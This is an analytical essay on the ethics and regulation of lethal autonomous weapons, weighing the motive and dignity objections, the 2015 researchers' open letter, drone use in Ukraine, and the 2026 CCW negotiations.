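A machine's lack of a motive does not seem to wrong its victim. If two soldiers each fire a lawful shot at an enemy, one to defend her country and the other to earn a bonus, we may think less of the second soldier, but it is hard to see what complaint his victim has that the first soldier's victim lacks. Motives matter to people under fire mainly because they affect what the shooter will do next. For example, a soldier paid per kill may ignore a white flag. What a machine does next depends on its programming, so in its case the concern is about reliability.

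Some motives for killing, such as racial contempt, seem to wrong the victim directly. But a machine has no contempt for anyone. For the objection to hold, a critic has to show that the absence of any regard for the victim is itself a wrong.

Skerker and colleagues attempt this with an argument about rights. Soldiers on opposite sides may kill each other, they suggest, because each gives up the right not to be attacked by the other. This hypothetical agreement models what soldiers accept when they enlist. Soldiers give up the right only to people who can have duties in return, including the duty to judge when to hold back, and a machine can't have duties. An officer also can't pass the permission to kill on to a machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's financial papers can't send them to another firm. An officer who sends a LAWS to choose its own human targets therefore breaks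 the agreement and wrongs the people it attacks. The argument doesn't rule out rifles, because the soldier chooses the target.

This is the best version of the motive objection because it explains how a machine's lack of understanding could wrong its victim. It also challenges Baker's comparison with dogs, because Skerker and colleagues hold that nobody can give up rights to animals either. On their view, an army that sends a dog to find and kill people also seems to do wrong.

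But the argument depends on their model of why soldiers may kill each other, which they admit is controversial. They leave out the more complicated case of conscripts, who never chose to enlist. They also assume that the machine does the targeting. If the officer targets whoever fits a description and the machine carries this out, the officer hasn't transferred permission to kill to anyone.

### What the dignity objection claims

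The dignity objection is that a machine violates a person's dignity by deciding to kill them, however accurate it is. The philosopher Peter Asaro believes that taking a life requires an informed human judgement, and that without a meaningful decision to use violence "the resulting deaths are meaningless and arbitrary". Christof Heyns called this "death by algorithm" and said that it treats people as "pests or objects" and gives them no chance to appeal to the attacker's humanity. Rosert and Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the weapon reduces its victim to a data point and has no conception of what it means to take a life.

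Their shared argument has three premises:

1. Every human being, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that forbids others to treat them as a mere object.
2. Killing someone is compatible with that worth only if a being that understands the value of life decides on that killing.
3. When a LAWS kills, no such being makes that decision.

Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to put dignity first, partly for tactical reasons. The objection that LAWS can't tell civilians from soldiers may hold only until the technology improves. It also implies that using LAWS against soldiers is acceptable, which Rosert and Sauer think it is not.

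### Baker's charge of awkwardness

In his 2018 article for The Strategy Bridge, Baker argues that the dignity objection is "awkward" but doesn't try to refute it. Drawing on the philosopher Remy Debes, he first says that people have only recently used "dignity" to mean the unearned worth of every human being. The word doesn't appear in the US Constitution, and campaigners against slavery rarely used it in this sense, which became common only after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Baker also calls the concept distinctly Western, and notes that China's submissions to the UN experts included essentially every major objection to LAWS except this one.

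This history matters little. Campaigners against slavery understood well enough what was wrong with treating people as property, whatever word they used. Rosert and Sauer reply to Baker that the law of war already relies on vague concepts, such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering.

Baker also argues that violations of dignity would often be invisible. He expects armies to prefer weapons that can run either autonomously or under remote control. If one of these kills someone, only the people operating it will know which mode it was in. Everyone else will know only that the victim's dignity may have been violated. Baker concedes that a violation nobody sees is still a violation, since a peeping Tom who is never caught has still invaded his victim's privacy. But he finds this too "ethereal" a basis for regulating something as crude as war, where the rules deal almost entirely with physical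 harm.

That concession leaves only a practical point about enforcement, which is that inspectors would struggle to prove that a state had broken a ban. This matters for anyone drafting a treaty, but it applies to any ban on autonomous attacks, whether the reason is dignity or the safety of civilians. The law of war already depends on facts that outsiders can't see, since proportionality depends on how much civilian harm an attacker expected.

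Baker's more serious complaint is that nobody has convincingly explained how the violation works. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, made the same complaint in a 2018 post for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). If dignity comes from our ability to make our own choices, every weapon that kills us destroys it. If it comes from our high rank among living things, being killed by any lower being, even an animal or a virus, is an affront, which Pop finds counter-intuitive. Baker could add that this view would make it wrong to use the dog in Syria, though a critic might accept that and say setting dogs on people is also degrading.

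### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, had already tried to explain this using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we intentionally do to a person, even in war, we must aim at them as a subject. Attackers owe their targets a kind of personal relationship, in which they recognise what makes someone a combatant. When a robot picks the target, this relationship seems to be missing, because in some sense nobody has decided whether that person should live or die.

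Sparrow himself acknowledges that the argument treats the robot as the killer, when we could equally regard it as a tool that an officer uses to kill. The officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does someone who lays a landmine or fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. If attackers can respect their victims while using these weapons, it isn't clear why they can't do so with a LAWS.

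Sparrow therefore relies on convention instead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Shared customs partly determine what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is still real. Sparrow thinks public hostility to killer robots shows a similar shared belief that sending a machine to kill people treats them like vermin. He admits this makes the case "(much) weaker" than critics of LAWS might like, but thinks it is still enough to justify a treaty.

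A published response, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the distinction between LAWS and accepted weapons "illusory". It adds that sending LAWS is consistent with respect if an army could permissibly send soldiers but would kill fewer civilians by using LAWS instead. Skerker and colleagues argue that the weapons people already regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which LAWS need not do.

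The response is convincing against the claim that LAWS destroy a relationship that missiles preserve, and Sparrow had partly conceded this point. It is less convincing against the argument from convention. The corpse example shows that a practice can be disrespectful without causing any extra pain, which also counts against Baker's claim that the rules of war are almost all about physical harm.

The evidence for the argument from convention is weak. Rosert and Sauer cite polls in which 55% of Americans opposed LAWS and 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI, but we can't tell from these figures why people objected. Some may have feared that the machines would malfunction, which has nothing to do with respect. Customs also change. Better technology can't answer this form of the dignity objection, but Sparrow's argument would lose much of its force if armies used LAWS for twenty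 years and the public got used to them.

### Doubts from a supporter of a ban

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who wants to ban LAWS, thinks campaigners shouldn't rely too heavily on dignity. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), she agrees that the weapons violate it but finds that other weapons do too, and that people disagree about what the word means. Her example is a South Korean university whose president, facing a boycott, promised to do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. She can't tell whether the promise also excludes all military research or only weapons that break the law.

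Sharkey is more convinced by the argument that machines can't reliably tell civilians from combatants or make moral judgements, and she sees no good reason to expect that they will learn. Rosert and Sauer fear that this kind of argument will stop holding as the technology improves. AI has improved so much since 2019 that their fear looks reasonable, at least for target recognition. But Sharkey is right that a vague principle is hard to turn into a rule.

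Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, tries to make the principle less vague. He thinks that what disturbs us is the idea of a being without consciousness deciding to kill one that has it. A very sophisticated machine might go to great lengths to protect human life, more than a frightened soldier would, but it still couldn't feel the weight of killing someone. Haiden then tests four explanations of why this would violate the victim's dignity:

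- **LAWS would teach us to see enemies as vermin.** Haiden calls this speculative, and says that we could guard against it by counting the deaths and making leaders justify them.
- **Victims couldn't plead for their lives.** He replies that engineers could program many of these weapons to accept surrender, and that such a machine might be more predictable than human captors, who sometimes torture or kill prisoners.
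- **The users would give up their own moral agency.** He answers that they still make a moral decision when they launch the weapon.
- **Using LAWS expresses disrespect.** He takes this more seriously, and compares it to a newspaper that sends a critic with no feeling for music to review a pianist. The pianist has some reason to feel slighted. But if the critic is widely read and the review will help his career, he may be glad that she came.

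Haiden concludes that none of these explanations shows that LAWS necessarily violate dignity. He thinks we first have to settle which acts express respect for conscious beings. His position is close to Sparrow's argument from convention, but he doesn't share Sparrow's confidence that the public has already decided the question.

His answer about pleading is incomplete. Accepting surrender is a legal duty, and engineers might be able to build a machine that does it. But Heyns was also thinking of mercy, which goes beyond what the law requires. A soldier may decide not to shoot an enemy who is asleep or weeping, even when the shot would be lawful. A LAWS would do the same only if someone had programmed it to, and an army has little reason to buy a weapon that spares lawful targets. Still, soldiers have no right to mercy from an enemy. Losing the chance of it makes war crueller but doesn't show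 that the machine has violated anyone's dignity.

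## Whether ethical use is enough to reject a ban

Even if Baker is right on every point so far, showing that a particular use of an autonomous weapon is ethical doesn't show that the weapon should be legal. An officer might send a machine into a building full of gunmen, where it attacks only them, the officer is accountable for the result, and nobody's dignity suffers. States might still have good reason to ban the machine.

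To get from ethical use to rejecting a ban, the argument needs a second premise:

1. Armies can use autonomous weapons ethically, at least in some settings.
2. States shouldn't ban a weapon that armies can use ethically.
3. So states shouldn't ban autonomous weapons.

Anti-personnel mines are a counterexample to the second premise. An army might mine the approaches to a remote border post, fence and signpost the field, record where every mine lies, and dig them all up when the war ends. The general law of armed conflict allows this, and it is hard to say whom it wrongs. But the 1997 treaty forbids its members to lay that minefield, just as it forbids them to scatter mines over farmland. The CCW already had rules about marking and recording minefields, but campaigners still wanted a ban because armies often lost the maps or retreated in a hurry, and their mines went on maiming people for decades.

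A mine can stay armed for years after the soldiers have gone home, while a small drone's battery soon runs down, so the comparison with mines doesn't show that states should ban autonomous weapons. But ethical use by careful armies isn't enough to decide whether to ban them, because the answer also depends on what would happen if everybody had these weapons.

Baker may not accept the second premise, because his thesis is only that the objections he considers don't justify a ban. But then any objection he has left out could still justify one.

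### The open letter of 2015

The best-known argument from general consequences is an open letter that the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) runs to four paragraphs, and its main argument has five steps:

1. Autonomous weapons will be feasible "within years, not decades".
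2. If any major military power develops them, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
3. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no expensive or rare materials, so every significant military power will mass-produce them. They will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
4. They will then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. They are ideal for assassinations, for subduing a population and for killing members of one ethnic group.
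5. States should therefore stop the race before it starts, by means of a ban.

All of this could be true even if a soldier who uses such a weapon does nothing wrong. The signatories accept that machines could spare the lives of their owner's soldiers, but add that this would make it easier to go to war. They also say that most AI researchers don't want to build weapons and don't want colleagues who build them to provoke a public backlash against the field.

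The 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Its example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. It excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets a human pilot chooses, but it didn't define "offensive".

Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the first signatories. Fourteen were current or former presidents of AI and robotics organisations. Stop Killer Robots (2015) highlighted signatories including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. When the total was 20,171, only 2,981 of the signatories were researchers in the field, and the total is now 34,378. The researchers' expertise supports the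 claim about feasibility, but it helps less with the claims about arms races and black markets, which are about politics.

The letter's weak point is the move from the third step to the fifth. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium because it is rare and hard to make. If autonomous weapons need only ordinary parts, they will spread easily, but a ban will be hard to enforce. Militias have so many Kalashnikovs partly because states made millions of them, so a ban could still do some good by stopping large arms manufacturers from making autonomous weapons. It would do less against a group that can build its own weapon from a hobby drone and downloaded software. In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, Simpson responded that states should regulate these weapons rather than ban them, and should put serious effort into arms control.

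Baker's book answers the letter only if it deals with arms races and the spread of cheap autonomous weapons. Neither subject appears in the chapter titles or the publisher's summary. If the chapters also omit them, Baker could be right about every objection he considers without weakening the letter's case for a ban. There seem to be no published reviews that take this up, only two endorsements on the publisher's page, from Martin Cook of the US Naval War College and David Whetham of King's College London, where Baker is a visiting fellow.

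### Galliott's attack and Walsh's reply

Two days after the announcement, Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots before changing his mind, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). Walsh, who works at the same university as Baker, replied to him in The Conversation.

Galliott first argued that no robot really kills without human intervention, because people program it and a commander decides to use it. Walsh called this false. He cited the SGR-A1, a Samsung sentry gun in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, which in automatic mode could kill anyone within four kilometres who didn't clearly raise their hands. They meant different things by "intervention", since Galliott had already accepted that nobody has to oversee the machine while it runs. Like Baker's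 comparison with a dog owner, Galliott's argument helps show who is to blame for a death, but it doesn't make an arms race less likely.

Galliott also pointed out that the letter's definition covers ships' guns like the Phalanx. Nobody objects to those, because they fire at fast-approaching objects far out at sea, where there are hardly any civilians to hit. Walsh answered that he and his colleagues had "nothing against defensive weapons". That exempts the Phalanx, but a sentry gun on a border is presumably defensive too, so the letter might not ban the machine that Walsh had just used as his example of a killer robot. An armed quadcopter is also hard to classify, because it can be used both to guard a base and to attack a village.

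Galliott suspected that the signatories were really afraid of sentient robots, which he thought nobody would ever build. Walsh replied, correctly, that the letter doesn't mention sentience, and that stupid machines could do plenty of harm.

Finally, Galliott claimed that UN bans are "virtually useless" because "bad guys" ignore them, and cited people who had lost legs to recently laid mines. Walsh listed bans that have worked, on biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers. China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before the ban, and by 2015 no army was using them. Some states have broken or refused to join the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, but Walsh thought the stigma had still limited the weapons' use, and states had destroyed 46 million mines.

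Walsh has the better argument here, because a mine ban that some states ignore can still prevent many people from losing their legs. But states are more likely to leave a ban when they feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the mine treaty. Blinding lasers were also easier to give up, because armies could fight well without them.

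Walsh's main complaint was that Galliott never said where an arms race would end. Anyone who opposes a ban should answer that, including Baker.

### The forecast of a supplementary role

When the book came out, Baker told UNSW that wars would involve more and more autonomous weapons, but he doubted that they would soon play more than a "supplementary" role. Over the medium term, he expected sophisticated systems to be too expensive to be common and simple ones to be limited in what they could do. He expected this to change only in the longer term, as sophisticated systems became cheaper and cheap ones improved.

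Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says drones account for over 95% of battlefield strikes in the war there (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). But that figure includes drones that people fly by remote control, so it doesn't measure autonomy.

AI has spread mainly as a guidance aid. The operator picks a target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to Trench Art, Ukraine began using this on a large scale in short-range drones in 2025 and in longer-range ones in 2026. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that autonomous navigation raises strike success rates from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that one company sells a guidance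 module for $50 to $100, and that a unit that used to need eight or nine drones to hit a target often needs only one or two.

These drones aren't LAWS as long as a person chooses the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets. Two reported cases involve more autonomy.

The earlier one is a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made it public. Ten drones, in a setting nicknamed "Terminator mode", reportedly cut their communications, searched an area and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes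 that Ukraine has not confirmed it.

In the other case, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on 6 July 2026, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that its operators had programmed in the petrol station as a rough destination and left AI to choose what to hit there. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, the investigators examined unexploded drones, found Nvidia computer modules with unencrypted data, and worked out from the code that the software had been trained to recognise targets such as propane tanks. This is better evidence than one developer's recollection, though it comes from a country at war with Russia.

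Baker's forecast has held up so far for weapons that choose their own targets. Even activists say that such strikes have happened only in select instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). His economic reasoning has held up less well, because a very cheap module has already made simple drones several times more effective. A programmer for Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, said that drones were not yet fully independent but could already track targets and guide themselves over the final approach. If software that chooses targets becomes as cheap as software that steers towards them, weapons that choose their own targets could quickly stop being supplementary.

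Baker also told UNSW that the UN believed autonomous weapons had already killed people in Yemen, but he seems to have named the wrong country. People usually cite a 2021 UN report on Libya, in which a panel of experts wrote that forces had used weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters. The panel didn't say outright that the drone had killed anyone.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

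The most attractive reason Baker reports against a ban is that a machine can take a soldier's place in danger. Ukraine is short of troops, and Livingstone's *'We don't have infantry'* (2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. An army in that position has a strong moral reason to use these machines.

However, most of this benefit comes from keeping the soldier at a distance, and remote control already does that. Autonomy adds to the benefit when jamming is heavy or pilots are scarce. Even then, much of the gain comes from software that guides a drone to a target a person has chosen. States could allow that software while banning weapons that select their own targets. The argument is also limited to lives saved on the side that owns the machines. Once both armies have them, soldiers on both sides face more machines designed to kill them.

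### Who would obey a ban

The other reason is that malign actors would ignore a ban and gain an advantage over everyone who obeyed it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate* similarly warns that efforts to ban military AI would make it harder for law-abiding nations to defend themselves.

This argument isn't very convincing about terrorists. To defeat a group that has machines that hunt people, an army needs ways to shoot drones down, not such machines of its own. The ban proposed in the 2015 letter would allow those defenses. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), one developer is already building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step.

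A rival army is a more serious problem, because cheating would be easy to hide. Inspectors can count mines as engineers destroy them, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may be the same machine as one that doesn't, with a different setting. A government could sign a treaty, train its soldiers to approve every strike, and change the setting in the first week of a war. As the Small Wars Journal article on the Chasiv Yar test points out, a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny. A software update can also turn a lawful weapon into a banned one after an inspection.

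Detection is sometimes possible. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could apparently tell what the Russian software was looking for because nobody had encrypted the data, but a government trying to evade a treaty would be more careful.

Weak verification is a problem for Baker too. He wants armies to limit where and how they use autonomous weapons, and an army that would secretly break a ban would also secretly break those limits. His supporters can say that a ban is riskier because it leaves the honest side without the weapons when the other side cheats. But if an army can cheat just by changing a setting, the honest side can change its settings too. It would have had less testing and practice than the cheater, but it would not be helpless. The compliance argument therefore supports continued research and good defences more clearly than it supports rejecting a ban.

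### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The states with the most advanced armies are among those that resist binding rules. On 29 October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

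The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted negotiators to finish a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 2028 instead, with fifteen days of negotiations each year.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, reports that a clear majority backed a binding protocol early in the week. By Friday night, supporters had given up "protocol" for "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included prohibitions and restrictions.

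The member states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. Any one state can block the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

This outcome affects the compliance argument, because a ban that the United States and Russia refuse to join would not restrain the armies that matter most in an arms race. But the mine treaty began similarly. Its supporters gave up on the CCW, negotiated elsewhere and went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. Løvold thinks states serious about autonomous weapons will now have to do the same.

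### Whether the argument reaches a two-tier treaty

A future treaty may well ban only some autonomous weapons. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the coming talks should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. This is the outline of a two-tier approach, which is compatible with Baker's case against banning the whole class.

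Baker would have trouble opposing a ban on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, because his own standard requires more control as the potential for unjustified harm rises. A weapon that roams without limits would fail that standard in almost any city.

The Campaign's proposed prohibition on targeting people is different, because it would forbid uses that Baker's comparison with dogs suggests are ethical. States have already drawn a line according to the target in the mine treaty, which bans mines that a person sets off but leaves anti-tank mines lawful. They did so knowing that some of the banned uses were harmless, and they could do the same with autonomous weapons. The abuses that the 2015 letter describes, such as assassination and ethnic killing, nearly all involve machines that target people. Examples of ethical use aren't enough to defeat this proposal, because Baker would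 have to show that allowing such machines has acceptable consequences overall.

A rule against targeting people but not objects also has weaknesses. An army could retrain software that recognises tanks to recognise soldiers. And if the Ukrainian investigators are right, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was looking for propane tanks, so a rule against targeting people would not have covered it.
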